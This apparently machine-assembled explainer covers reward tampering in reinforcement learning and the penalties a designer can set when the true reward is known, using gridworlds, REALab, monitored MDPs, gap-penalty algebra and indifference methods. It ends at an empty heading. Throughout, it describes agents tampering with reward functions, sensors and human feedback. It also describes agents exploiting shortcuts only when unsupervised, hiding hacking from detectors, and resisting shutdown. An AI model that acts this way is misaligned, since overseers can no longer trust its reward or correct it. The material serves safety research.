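# Penalties for reward tampering when the designer knows the true reward

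## True reward, observed reward and reward tampering

Reward tampering occurs when an agent that learns from a reward signal interferes with the process that produces the signal instead of doing the task the reward should measure. For example, a cleaning robot might cover its own dirt sensor, which raises its score but leaves the floor dirty. A designer who can see both how clean the floor is and what score the robot receives, as is often possible in a simulation, can compare the two and subtract a penalty when they do not match. Whether this works depends on the form and size of the penalty and on how reliable the source of the true score is.

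### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, the agent, to make a series of decisions. At each time step the agent is in some *state* and takes an *action*, and the two together determine the probability of each possible next state. Each state has a *reward*, which is a number. In chess, for example, the states are board positions, the actions are moves, and the reward is zero until the end of the game, when it is −1, 0 or 1. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP.

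The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward over a whole run of the task, called an episode. The total is the *return*, and it often gives less weight to later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after the first counts about a third as much. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The *optimization horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards count when training credits an action. It matters for tampering because tampering often takes effort now and brings reward later.

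The agent learns by trying actions, partly at random, without being told which are right. Training makes an action more likely when a higher return than usual followed it. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, note that powerful agents often find strategies this way that no human had thought of, in games such as Go and StarCraft. The agent can also find strategies that the designer didn't want.

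Language models learn from reward in much the same way, with a prompt as the starting state and a written answer as the sequence of actions. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model to estimate the expected reward, so that training can tell a good result from an average one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need this second model. For each question, the language model writes a group of answers, 64 in the original experiments, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores each one. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer. Suppose 16 of the 64 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each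 right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. According to *MM-Doc-R1* (2026), GRPO became more widely used with reasoning models like DeepSeek-R1. It now has several close variants.

This arithmetic does not depend on how an answer earned its score. If the task is to write code that passes some tests, an answer that rewrites the tests so that they always pass gets the same +1.7 as an answer that solves the problem. *DeepSeekMath* notes that current methods rely fully on the reward signal, although about 20% of the labels are wrong even in PRM800K, a carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning.

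### When the observed reward is not the true one

Random labelling errors have some chance of averaging out over many examples. An error that favours the same behaviour every time does not average out, and training will find it. To describe errors of this kind, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, added one ingredient to the MDP. Their corrupt-reward Markov decision process has a true reward function R*, which scores each state by what the designer wants, and a corruption function C, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes:

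R̂(s) = C(s, R*(s))

R* is the *true reward* and R̂ is the *observed reward*, which some papers call the proxy reward. The agent receives only R̂. The *gap* is Δ = R̂ − R*.

One of the paper's examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shower, C returns 1 whatever the true reward is. Suppose that C returns the true reward unchanged in all other states. If the true reward in the shower is 0, because the robot is of no use to its owner there, the gap between observed and true reward is 1 in the shower and 0 in the rest of the house. A robot that maximizes observed reward will therefore go to the shower and stay there.

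Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by true reward alone. Its regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the environment from the start. They prove that no agent can reliably keep its regret low without some assumption about the form the corruption can take. They point out that assuming the difference between true and observed reward is always small would rule out all their examples, since a corrupt state may have the highest possible observed reward and a true reward of zero.

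In this definition C stays fixed, and the agent moves to a state where C returns a wrong value. Even wireheading, the literature's term for an agent hijacking its own reward channel, counts only as reaching a state where R̂ and R* are far apart. The state therefore has to include the sensors, wiring and code behind the reward, as well as ordinary objects such as furniture. The definition also covers every way the two rewards can differ, including some that few people would call tampering.

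### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter use a small game to show what tampering looks like in numbers. The agent moves around a board of square cells and can push objects. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and doesn't want rocks there. Two parameters set what each object is worth, and at every step the agent receives

R̂ = θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal) + θ_rock × (rocks in goal)

At the start, θ_diamond is +1 and θ_rock is −1, as the user wants, so the observed reward equals the true reward. But each parameter also occupies a cell on the board, and its sign flips when the agent walks onto that cell.

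The published code, in DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, fills in the details. The main level has one diamond, three rocks and a goal area of four cells, so everything fits. The program keeps a separate tally of the true reward, which the agent does not see. The rewards per step work out as follows:

| Situation | Observed reward | True reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in goal, parameters untouched | +1 | +1 | 0 |
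| All four objects in goal, parameters untouched | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Diamond in goal, rock parameter flipped | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| All four objects in goal, rock parameter flipped | +4 | −2 | 6 |

An honest agent can get at most +1 per step. With the rock parameter flipped, an agent can get +4, while the user's score falls to −2. In the third row, the agent has already tampered, but there is no gap between its reward and the user's score because no rock has reached the goal. The gap can appear many steps after the tampering that causes it.

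Flipping the parameter earns no reward by itself, but a standard agent learns to do it because an action's return includes later rewards. Episodes in DeepMind's suite last at most 100 steps and have no discounting. Suppose an honest agent takes 10 steps to deliver its diamond and then collects 1 on each of the remaining 90, for a return of 90. Suppose a tampering agent takes 50 steps to flip the parameter and push all four objects into place. Ignoring what it earns on the way, it then collects 4 on each of the remaining 50 steps, for an observed return of 200 and a true return of −100.

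Discounting makes the delay matter more. If the task went on forever, a reward of 4 per step would be worth more than a reward of 1 per step that started k steps earlier, as long as 4γᵏ > 1. At γ = 0.99 that allows a delay of up to 137 steps, and at γ = 0.9 only 13. The horizon can therefore determine whether tampering or honest work earns more reward on the same board.

The agent doesn't need to understand any of this in advance. If it wanders over the rock parameter during random exploration and later bumps a rock into the goal, it gets +1 where it used to get −1, and training builds on that. Everitt and Hutter describe the situation as a diagram of causes, in which two routes lead from an action to later reward. One runs through the objects on the board, and this is the route the designer had in mind. The other runs through the parameters. An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable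 if controlling that variable could raise the quantity that training maximizes, and here a standard agent has such an incentive over the rock parameter as well as over the diamond. (The exception is a reward function that already gives the maximum everywhere, which leaves nothing to gain.)

Training experiments show the same thing, at least at toy scale. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter trained a standard agent in a version of the game where the agent changes the rules by pushing a word around the board. The agent quickly learned to tamper. It collected more observed reward than an agent whose objective gave it no reason to tamper, but did much worse at gathering diamonds, so anyone comparing the two by observed reward alone would have picked the wrong one.

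### What an agent can tamper with

The rock parameter is part of the reward function, the program that turns a situation into a score. Tampering with this function is the most direct kind of reward tampering. Everitt and Hutter give a more realistic hypothetical example, in which an automated system administrator finds that one variable in the computer's memory matches its reward perfectly. It raises that variable far beyond its normal range, then encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it again.

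An agent can also falsify the program's inputs without changing the program. It might glue a picture in front of the camera, or a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination. Everitt and Hutter also have a version of the diamond game for this, in which the reward function counts the diamonds visible in the goal area. The agent can stick fake diamonds onto its own view, so that the reward function works correctly but counts diamonds that don't exist.

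The third target is the people who give feedback. Many systems learn their reward function from human judgements and keep updating it during training, which gives the agent a reason to influence those judgements. An example from the same paper has two advisers, an expert who truthfully reports that the user wants diamonds and a fool who always says "rock". The agent gets a reward of 1 each time it gathers what the latest advice named. It starts with the expert's advice and has two actions left. A search for a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, so two searches bring an average reward of 0.5. If the agent instead asks the fool first, it is certain to gather a rock with its second action and get a reward of 1. A standard agent therefore learns to consult the fool, and the user gets no diamonds.

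All three differ from a more familiar failure, which Everitt and Hutter call *reward gaming*. In 2016 Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. Its observed reward was high, but its true reward, which depended on finishing well, was close to zero. The agent did not change the scoring program or its inputs, or influence a judge. From the start, the points were a poor measure of what the designers wanted. The term *reward hacking* covers both gaming and tampering, and means any case where an agent gets a high observed reward and a low true one.

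The remedies differ as well. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes loopholes like the one in the boat race to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm, so the natural remedy is to write a better reward. In the diamond game, rewriting the reward would not help, because it was already right when training began. The corrupt-reward MDP, however, does not distinguish the two cases. C returns too high a number in both the boat's lagoon and the robot's shower, and a designer who sees only the gap cannot tell from its size which of the two has happened.

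Everitt and Hutter also describe input tampering, in which the agent falsifies the reward program's inputs, as a variety of gaming, since the agent fools the program without changing it. Here it counts as tampering because the agent changes something between the world and the score, for example by gluing a picture to a camera.

### Two jobs for one reward

In most RL research, a single number both measures how well the agent did and trains it. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, argue that these are separate functions. Reward as *evaluation* indicates how well a policy performs the intended task, while reward as *feedback* is what the learning algorithm uses to change the policy. One number can serve both functions in an ordinary simulator because the reward reaches the learning algorithm through a channel that no action in the simulation can affect. Kumar and colleagues call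 this the secure feedback assumption. They accept that it holds in simulators and may hold in some real systems with careful isolation, such as a robot that works away from the machines that compute its reward.

It fails when the feedback comes from something the agent can influence. The main example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant gets the user hooked on addictive games, the user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up. The user might not have agreed to this beforehand. The assistant should be evaluated by what the user wanted before any manipulation, which it cannot change, but it learns from ratings that it can change.

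REALab, the paper's software, builds this difference into a simulated 3D world where an agent picks up apples. The true reward comes directly from the internal state of the simulation and is used only to grade the agent. Feedback has to travel through physical objects in the world. One design stores a number as the distance between two blocks. The feedback provider moves a block to write a reward, and the agent reads the distance. An agent that pushes the blocks apart changes its own reward, and some of the agents the team trained learned to move them. Since the software records both the number written and the number read, it can measure the corruption exactly. There is no principled way to tell whether the agent tampered "actively" or only bumped into the blocks while exploring. Kumar and colleagues recommend looking at corruption and true performance together, against a baseline agent.

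The designer in this scheme knows the true reward function. In REALab, the designer can use a copy of it to generate the feedback, so every number written to the blocks is correct. But the agent still learns from the number it reads, and it can reach the blocks before it reads them.

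## Why penalize tampering if the true reward is known?

In a simulator like REALab, the designer already has the number that training ought to use. The obvious thing to do is to train the agent on it, and then a penalty for tampering seems pointless. This objection has three premises:

1. The designer can compute the true reward wherever the agent acts.
2. The designer controls which number the learning algorithm uses.
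3. An agent trained on the true reward gains nothing by changing the observed one.

If all three hold, the designer should train on R* and ignore R̂. Simple algebra supports the objection. Subtracting the gap from the observed reward gives

R̂ − Δ = R̂ − (R̂ − R*) = R*

In the diamond game, with the rock parameter flipped and all four objects in the goal, this is 4 − 6 = −2, which is the user's score. An agent that pays the full gap as a penalty and an agent trained on R* receive the same number at every step, so training changes them in the same way. (Multiplying the gap by a weight other than one does give a different quantity.)

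The second premise fails in REALab itself, where the agent can push the blocks after the designer has set them. But the agent could tamper just as easily with a penalty sent through the same blocks, so this failure doesn't justify a penalty. The third premise holds as long as the agent's tampering can't affect R* too.

Even when all three premises hold, training on the true reward is not always the quickest way to raise it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that, for language models, training on a proxy reward can work better for the first few passes through the data. One factor is how much the scores vary. If nearly every early answer gets the same true score, training has little basis for distinguishing good answers from bad ones. With longer training on the proxy, the true reward levels off sooner than it would with training on the true reward, and it may fall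 because of reward hacking. This is a reason to keep some of the observed reward early on, but not a reason to subtract the whole gap from it. The case for a penalty depends mostly on the first premise.

### The true reward as a research instrument

The practice of giving an experiment a second, hidden score goes back to DeepMind's 2017 gridworlds paper. Each environment has a reward function R, which the agent receives, and a performance function R*, which it does not. The paper calls an environment a specification problem if the two functions differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same and the difficulty lies elsewhere.

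In one environment the agent should water tomato plants, each of which has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The observed reward counts the tomatoes that look watered, while R* counts the tomatoes that are actually watered. If the agent steps into a cell with a bucket, all the tomatoes look watered. DeepMind trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to use the bucket. Someone who saw only the observed reward would have judged these runs successful.

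Another environment has a shortcut across a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Stepping on the tile reduces the observed reward by 30 points only if the supervisor is present, while R* includes the 30-point penalty in both cases. A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was away. Language models behaved similarly in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), averaging 25.8 points of observed reward in this environment but only 12.3 of hidden reward. If the original rules applied, the 13.5-point gap means that they took the unsupervised shortcut in about 45% of all episodes, or about 90% of the episodes without a supervisor.

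DeepMind did not intend agents to train on R*. The paper notes that in real applications the designer has no access to it either, because it exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants. Each performance function also fits one environment and need not apply to another version of the same problem. An agent trained by "peeking" at it would therefore not count as progress. By this standard, training on R* would teach researchers little about what to do elsewhere, even where it worked. It also would not always work. In the robustness problems the agents already train on the true reward, and A2C and Rainbow still failed some of them, for example by running straight at a lava lake whose edge had moved by one cell since training.

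Larger training environments are closer to real applications in that their true reward is harder to determine. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) write that determining the true reward in advanced agent environments takes substantial resources and depends on judgement, so they built a small arithmetic task where a program can compute it exactly.

### Four kinds of access

A designer may know the true reward, R*, on every step, on a sample of steps, only afterwards, or only in a test environment. If the designer knows it on every step, the objection is right, because subtracting the full gap between the observed reward and R* has no advantage over training on R*.

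The penalty is useful when the designer can check the true reward on only a sample of steps. Suppose the designer checks each step with probability f. The agent receives R̂ − Δ/f on checked steps and R̂ on the rest. Averaged over many steps, the agent receives R̂ − Δ, which is the true reward. The idea comes from statistics, where *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) uses the same correction to estimate an average from many predictions that are easy to obtain and a few labels that are hard to obtain.

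The robot in the shower has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. If the designer checks a fraction f = 0.1 of steps, the robot receives 1 nine times out of ten and 1 − 10 = −9 one time in ten, so the average is 0. An honest step with a true reward of 1 has no gap, so it receives exactly 1 whether or not anyone checks it. The designer could instead use only the true rewards from checked steps and scale them up. The honest step would then receive 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, which has the right average but is much noisier. Throwing away the unchecked steps would waste nine tenths of the data. The penalty gives a less noisy signal as long as most steps are honest.

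This works only if every kind of step has some chance of being checked and the choice of steps to check doesn't depend on what the check would find. The averages also match exactly only when the size of an update is proportional to the reward. That isn't true in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because a single −9 would increase that divisor for every answer in the group.

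In the yellow tile example, the agent can tell when no check is coming. In those episodes f is zero, and no penalty in the other episodes can deter it. DeepMind suggests random inspections as one remedy. If the agent could not see whether the supervisor was there, it would lose 15 points on average for stepping on the tile, which would deter it from any shortcut that saves fewer than 15 steps.

Sometimes the agent can also influence whether anyone checks. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this by adding a second process, the monitor, to an ordinary MDP. The environment produces a reward after every action, but the monitor determines whether the agent sees it. When the reward is hidden, the agent receives the symbol ⊥ ("unobservable") instead. The agent's goal still includes the rewards it doesn't see. For example, a household robot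 that spills water has still done something bad if its owner is out and can't tell it so.

In the paper's example, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C. Moving from B to A gives a reward of −10, and moving back gives 2. Moving from B to C gives 1, and moving back gives −1. Before each move, the agent can ask for monitoring without losing any reward. The best it can do over many moves is to go back and forth between B and C, for a total reward of 0 per round trip. But if the learning algorithm counts ⊥, the unobserved reward, as zero, the agent learns to go to A unmonitored and ask for monitoring on the way back. It then records a reward of 2 per round trip, while the true total is −8.

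A penalty can fail in the same way if nobody measures the gap in some part of the environment. Applying no penalty there amounts to assuming that the gap is zero, so training will favour tampering there.

Leaving the unseen rewards out of the update does not work either. In a set of three-by-three gridworlds, Parisi and colleagues found that an agent trained this way kept asking for monitoring even though it cost 0.2 per step. What did work was to keep a running average of the rewards seen for each state and action, and to use that average whenever the reward was hidden. They prove that this method converges to the best policy under three conditions:

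- The agent can keep returning to every combination of environment state and monitor state.
- Every reward in the environment is visible at least some of the time.
- The monitor never shows a false reward.

When the rewards were noisy, an agent that always saw them learned up to twice as fast as one that did not. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) drops the condition that every reward is sometimes visible. Without it, the paper's method converges to a minimax-optimal policy, the one that does best if the unseen rewards are as bad as they could be.

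If the designer learns the true score after the episode but before the training update, they can train on the true return of the whole episode. However, one number at the end of 100 steps gives little information about which steps mattered. Keeping the observed rewards and subtracting the total gap between the observed and true returns at the end preserves some of that information. In the diamond game, the tampering agent had an observed return of 200 and a true return of −100, so the deduction would be 300. Discounting weakens this deduction. At γ = 0.99, a deduction that comes 100 steps after an action counts for only 37% of its size, and a short optimization horizon would exclude it altogether. A designer who knows the gap at each step can avoid this by recording each deduction at the step where the gap arose.

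If the score arrives after the update, it can only guide later training, and it may also be wrong by then. Parisi and colleagues point out that the spilled water might dry before the owner comes home, or that the robot might spill water only where the owner won't notice.

A designer who has access to the true reward only in a test environment can use either method there and neither one anywhere else. The identity implies that a penalty equal to the gap produces the same training as the true reward, and therefore the same policy, so the penalty's effect can't carry over any better. How well what the agent learns from the true reward carries over depends on how similar the new situation is. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) trained a plant-watering robot that saw rewards in only one half of a room. A neural network estimated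 the rewards for the other half, and the robot watered the plants there properly. When the unmonitored half also contained cacti, which should not get water, the robot watered them about as often as the plants.

### Two other reasons for a penalty

A designer may be able to recognize tampering without being able to measure success. Deciding whether a large program does what its user needs can take an expert hours, but comparing the test files before and after the agent's work takes a moment. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) write in *SimHack* that reward hacking in coding tasks is often detectable but difficult to prevent, partly because complex training environments are hard to secure against it. A designer can apply a flat penalty for each detected attempt without measuring success. The penalty can also apply before the observed and true rewards differ. In the diamond game, a program that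 monitors the rock parameter can flag the flip before any rock reaches the goal.

Detecting tampering doesn't measure how well the agent did its task, so the observed reward is still needed for that. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained only on a penalty for breaking checkable rules ended with a success rate of zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. Deng and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty, which is that intervening during training gives models an incentive to hide their hacking from the detector. Even if tampering is easy to detect at first, detection may not stay reliable once training depends on it.

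The other reason is that the designer may want the agent to stay averse to tampering where nobody checks. Training on R* makes an agent indifferent to the observed reward, so it avoids tampering only when tampering wastes time or harms the task. To make tampering score worse than its effect on the task alone would, the penalty must exceed the gap between the observed and true rewards.

*IR³* (2026) shows the difference between two ways to repair a language model that has learned to exploit its reward. Both start by splitting an estimate of that reward into a clean part and a hacking part. The designer can train on the clean part alone, which removes the incentive to hack, or also subtract the hacking part, which discourages answers that exploit a flaw even if they are good by the clean measure. Only the second method gives the model a reason to avoid hacking as such, and experiments are needed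 to show whether that aversion persists after the checks end.

### Learning without any access

Suppose now that nobody can see the true reward, and the agent has only R̂ to go on. Everitt and colleagues state their impossibility result for this case, the no-free-lunch theorem, as follows. Let rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and let M be a class of environments that includes every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Then for every policy π, starting state s₀ and time t,

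Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ max Reg(M, π′, s₀, t)

Reg is a policy's highest regret in any environment in the class, and the maximum is over all policies π′. So even the best policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. For example, a robot in a house with a shower and a kitchen might observe a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. In one version of the house, these are the true rewards. In the mirror version, the true rewards are 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen, and the corruption function reverses both. The robot observes the same rewards in either house, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends k of ten steps in the shower, its true return is k in the first house and 10 − k in the mirror house. The best possible return is 10 in each, so its regrets are 10 − k and k. These add up to 10, so the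 larger one is at least 5, which is half the worst policy's regret of 10.

Everitt and colleagues also show that assuming that corruption is rare isn't enough. They construct a class of environments with at most two corrupt states, plenty of high rewards and free movement between states. In these environments, an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one still does almost as badly as possible. When ten states could be corrupt, it loses 0.9 of a possible 1 per step in the long run. Assumptions about the shape of the corruption can help more. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) prove that learning is possible if the corruption is "spiky" enough, meaning roughly that corrupt rewards stand out sharply from those of nearby states. Their algorithm found the corrupt states in two simple gridworlds.

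Another way out is to get information about a state from somewhere else. In ordinary RL the agent learns the reward of the shower only while standing in the shower, where the sensor is broken, so nothing ever contradicts the false reading. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that can receive reports about one state while in another, for example from a supervisor who evaluates a described situation. They assume that reports received in certain safe states are always correct, and that at most q of the other states produce false reports. If the agent can travel between all states, it can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time, provided that for each state at least one of these holds:

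- The agent can receive a report about it in a safe state.
- The agent can receive reports about it in more than 2q different states.

A single report from a safe state is enough to establish the true reward, and a reliable oracle gives the designer such a report. Without one, the agent relies on the majority of reports. If at most one room in the house, such as the shower, corrupts reports, then three rooms are enough because the two accurate reports form a majority. If the agent then maximizes the true reward, its average regret per step falls to zero.

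The guaranteed time is finite but can be very long. For ten states, four actions and an average journey of at most five steps between any two states, the bound in the proof is about 21 billion steps. The vote also works only if the errors depend on where the agent receives the report, as they do with a broken sensor. If a supervisor misjudges the shower the same way whichever room the robot is in, the reports all contain the same error.

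## Forms of the penalty and the behaviour each one favours

A designer who can measure the gap, Δ = R̂ − R*, still has to decide how to turn it into a penalty. The gap can be negative as well as positive, because a sensor can read too low as well as too high, and the obvious penalties differ mainly in how they treat a negative gap. Each one takes some function of the gap, multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the observed reward:

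- Signed penalty: R̂ − λΔ
- One-sided penalty: R̂ − λ max(0, Δ)
- Absolute penalty: R̂ − λ|Δ|

The one-sided penalty uses only the positive part of the gap, so it penalises the agent only when its score is too high. The absolute penalty also applies when the score is too low. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise treats errors in both directions equally, because it measures a policy's misalignment by the average of |Δ| over everything the policy does.

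### One example, three penalties

Suppose that a cleaning robot has three options at each step. It can do honest work, removing 6 units of dirt while its sensor reports 6. It can inflate its score, removing 2 units and making the sensor report 10. Or it can understate its score, removing 6 units and making the sensor report 3. At a weight of 2, the robot receives the following:

| Behaviour | True reward | Observed reward | Gap | Signed | One-sided | Absolute |
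|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Inflation | 2 | 10 | 8 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Understatement | 6 | 3 | −3 | 9 | 3 | −3 |

All three penalties deter inflation, but under the signed penalty the robot earns more from understatement than from honest work. Replacing R̂ with R* + Δ shows why:

R̂ − λΔ = R* + (1 − λ)Δ

At λ = 1 the last term vanishes and the robot receives its true reward. Above 1, the factor 1 − λ is negative, so the robot gains by tampering to push its observed reward below the true one. A robot that used to cover its dirt sensor would learn to smear it instead. If it could make the sensor read 0, it would receive a reward of 12. The floor would be just as clean, but anyone who relied on the sensor would get false readings.

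Suppose the true reward is 6, the penalty has a weight λ of 2, and the robot chooses the sensor reading. Under the signed penalty, the robot loses one point for each point it adds to the reading. Under the one-sided penalty, it gains one point for each point up to 6 and loses one for each point beyond. Under the absolute penalty, it gains three points for each point up to 6 and loses one for each point beyond. An accurate reading is therefore the robot's best choice under the one-sided and absolute penalties. If λ is below 1, an accurate reading is no longer the best choice, because the robot still gains 1 − λ for each point above 6.

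A smaller weight can be enough if tampering gets in the way of the work. Inflation pays 10 − 8λ in the example and honest work pays 6, so honest work wins at any weight above 0.5. That threshold depends on the 4 units of dirt that the robot leaves behind while it tampers. In general, if honest work has a true reward of H, it beats an act with a true reward of T and a positive gap Δ when

λ > 1 − (H − T)/Δ

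For the robot, this threshold is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. If the robot could inflate its score by 8 and still remove 5 units of dirt, the weight would have to exceed 0.875. If it could remove all 6 units, the weight would have to exceed 1. A designer who doesn't know how much the tampering interferes with the task would therefore want a weight above 1, but above 1 the signed penalty favours understatement.

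*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a signed penalty with a weight above 1. It subtracts η times the hacking part of its reward estimate from the clean part, which is the same as subtracting 1 + η times the hacking part from the whole estimate, so the weight is above 1 for any positive η. The model still can't gain by understating the reward, because the hacking part is built from features that can only add to the reward and so, apart from a constant, can't go below zero.

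In another version, Beigi and colleagues adjust the weight automatically. The designer sets a ceiling for the average hacking part, typically 10–20% of its level in the original model. The weight rises while the average is above the ceiling and falls while it is below. The designer no longer has to guess the right weight but has to decide how much hacking to tolerate.

### Tampering that keeps paying

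In the cleaning example, each act affects the reward of a single step. An agent that rewires its grader can profit at every later step. Suppose that one act adds 1 to the observed reward of each step that follows. The act is worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the discounted extra reward from tampering totals 99. A one-time penalty of 10 does not deter the agent, which earns it back in 11 steps. At γ = 0.9, the total is only 9, so the same penalty works. It would also work at γ = 0.99 if the optimization horizon were ten steps, because the extra reward would then total about 9.5.

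*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a proof along these lines. If an agent can set every future reward to a number larger than any genuine reward, doing so is optimal whatever the agent believes about the state of the world. A fixed fine would not change this for a sufficiently patient agent, because the value of lasting tampering grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

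A penalty on the gap between the observed and true reward grows with the duration of the tampering, because it applies at every step. At a weight of 1 it cancels the extra reward, and at a weight of 2 the agent loses 1 per step, or about 100 in total. But the designer has to keep measuring the gap. If the designer stops after 20 steps, an agent facing a weight of 2 loses about 18 during those steps and gains about 81 afterwards, so it still comes out ahead by tampering.

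A designer can limit the reward from tampering instead of penalising it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) considers an agent whose reward is the number of paperclips that a sensor reports, and caps the reward at, say, 5,000 per step, a high estimate of what the agent could honestly produce. At γ = 0.99, tampering then can't bring in more than 500,000 in total discounted reward. Tampering also diverts resources from making paperclips, so in some cases the cap alone removes the incentive to tamper. The cap may not be enough for an agent that honestly makes 1,000 paperclips per step, because it could still gain up to 4,000 more per step by tampering. The right cap may also change over the agent's lifetime, so the paper proposes a terminal through which people can update it.

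A designer could also penalise the agent once, at the moment of tampering, for all the future gains. The penalty would have to match what the agent expects to gain.

### Indifference and aversion

An agent is indifferent to tampering if a change in its observed reward, with the true reward held fixed, neither benefits nor harms it, and averse if such a change harms it. The signed penalty at a weight of 1 makes the agent indifferent. The one-sided penalty at a weight above 1 makes it averse to inflation, and the absolute penalty makes it averse to errors in both directions.

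Aversion allows for some error in measurement. At a weight of 2, the designer could miss almost half of the gap and the robot would still lose reward by inflating its readings, even if doing so took no time away from its work. But the robot also becomes averse to gaps that it did not cause. Suppose a faulty sensor in one room adds 8 to every reading, so that cleaning the room without tampering has a true reward of 6 and an observed reward of 14. At a weight of 2, the robot would receive 14 − 2 × 8 = −2 for cleaning the room, so it does better to stay out. An indifferent robot would receive 6 and clean it.

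*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) shows how to make an agent indifferent to a change of reward partway through its task. The example is a robot at a concert where half of the people who arrive are old enough to drink. At the door, the robot can give each person a wristband, refuse them one, or ask for ID, in which case it loses 1 point. A person's looks suggest the right age group two thirds of the time. A human then checks the person's ID with a 1% chance. If the check shows that the robot was wrong, the robot loses 1 point and the human corrects the mistake. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 point for serving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

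A robot that maximizes the sum of the two rewards gives everyone a wristband. It can expect 0.99 points per person this way, compared with about 0.50 if it goes by looks. To prevent this, the designer adds a single payment when the robot moves from the door to the bar. Armstrong and O'Rourke call it a corrective reward, and it is also known as a compensatory reward. With R for the door reward and R′ for the bar reward, the payment is

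C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the total the robot could expect under the door reward if it acted as well as possible from then on. V(R′) is the total it expects under the bar reward, given how it will in fact behave. When the robot receives the compensating reward C, its expected total is V(R′) + C = V*(R), so nothing it might earn at the bar affects its choices at the door. Under the door reward alone, going by looks loses an average of 1/300 of a point per person and giving everyone a wristband loses 1/200, so the robot goes by looks. At the bar, it has already received C, so only R′ affects its choices, and it serves everyone who has a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that, in general, this method makes the agent's policy optimal for R before the change and for R′ after it.

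The same formula gives the right penalty for the act that adds 1 to the reward at every later step. The act raises the agent's expected return by about 100, so the penalty is about −100. To calculate it, the designer must know when the change happens, have both reward functions, and be able to predict the returns from each, including how the agent will behave under the new one. The designer does not need to understand the reward functions in detail. The prediction must also match the agent's own. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if the agent's model of the world is wrong, the designer should calculate with that model rather than the correct one. If the designer expects the tampering to add 0.9 per step and the agent expects 1, it will still expect to gain about 10 by tampering.

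Exact indifference is also fragile because the agent would lose nothing by deleting the corrective reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest multiplying V(R′) in the formula by a number slightly below 1, which should make the corrective reward more stable and probably wouldn't change the agent's behaviour.

A similar difficulty arises with shutdown buttons. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. If the agent has no preference among these actions in themselves but prefers what it expects to happen when the button is not pressed, it will reliably prevent the pressing. If it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is pressed, it will press the button itself. A reward for shutdown that is meant to make the agent indifferent would therefore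 lead it to resist shutdown if the reward were too small and to seek shutdown if it were too large.

An agent can have no influence on its reward function on average and still tamper with it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a chess example in which a coin toss decides which colour the agent plays, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the colours. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the agent has changed nothing on average, but it now gets its reward for losing, which is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore argue for a stronger condition, that the reward function should depend only on facts about the environment that the agent can learn but not change. A penalty on the gap between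 observed and true reward would also catch the swap if the designer measured the gap in each game, since each deliberate loss has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

### A gap is not the same as tampering

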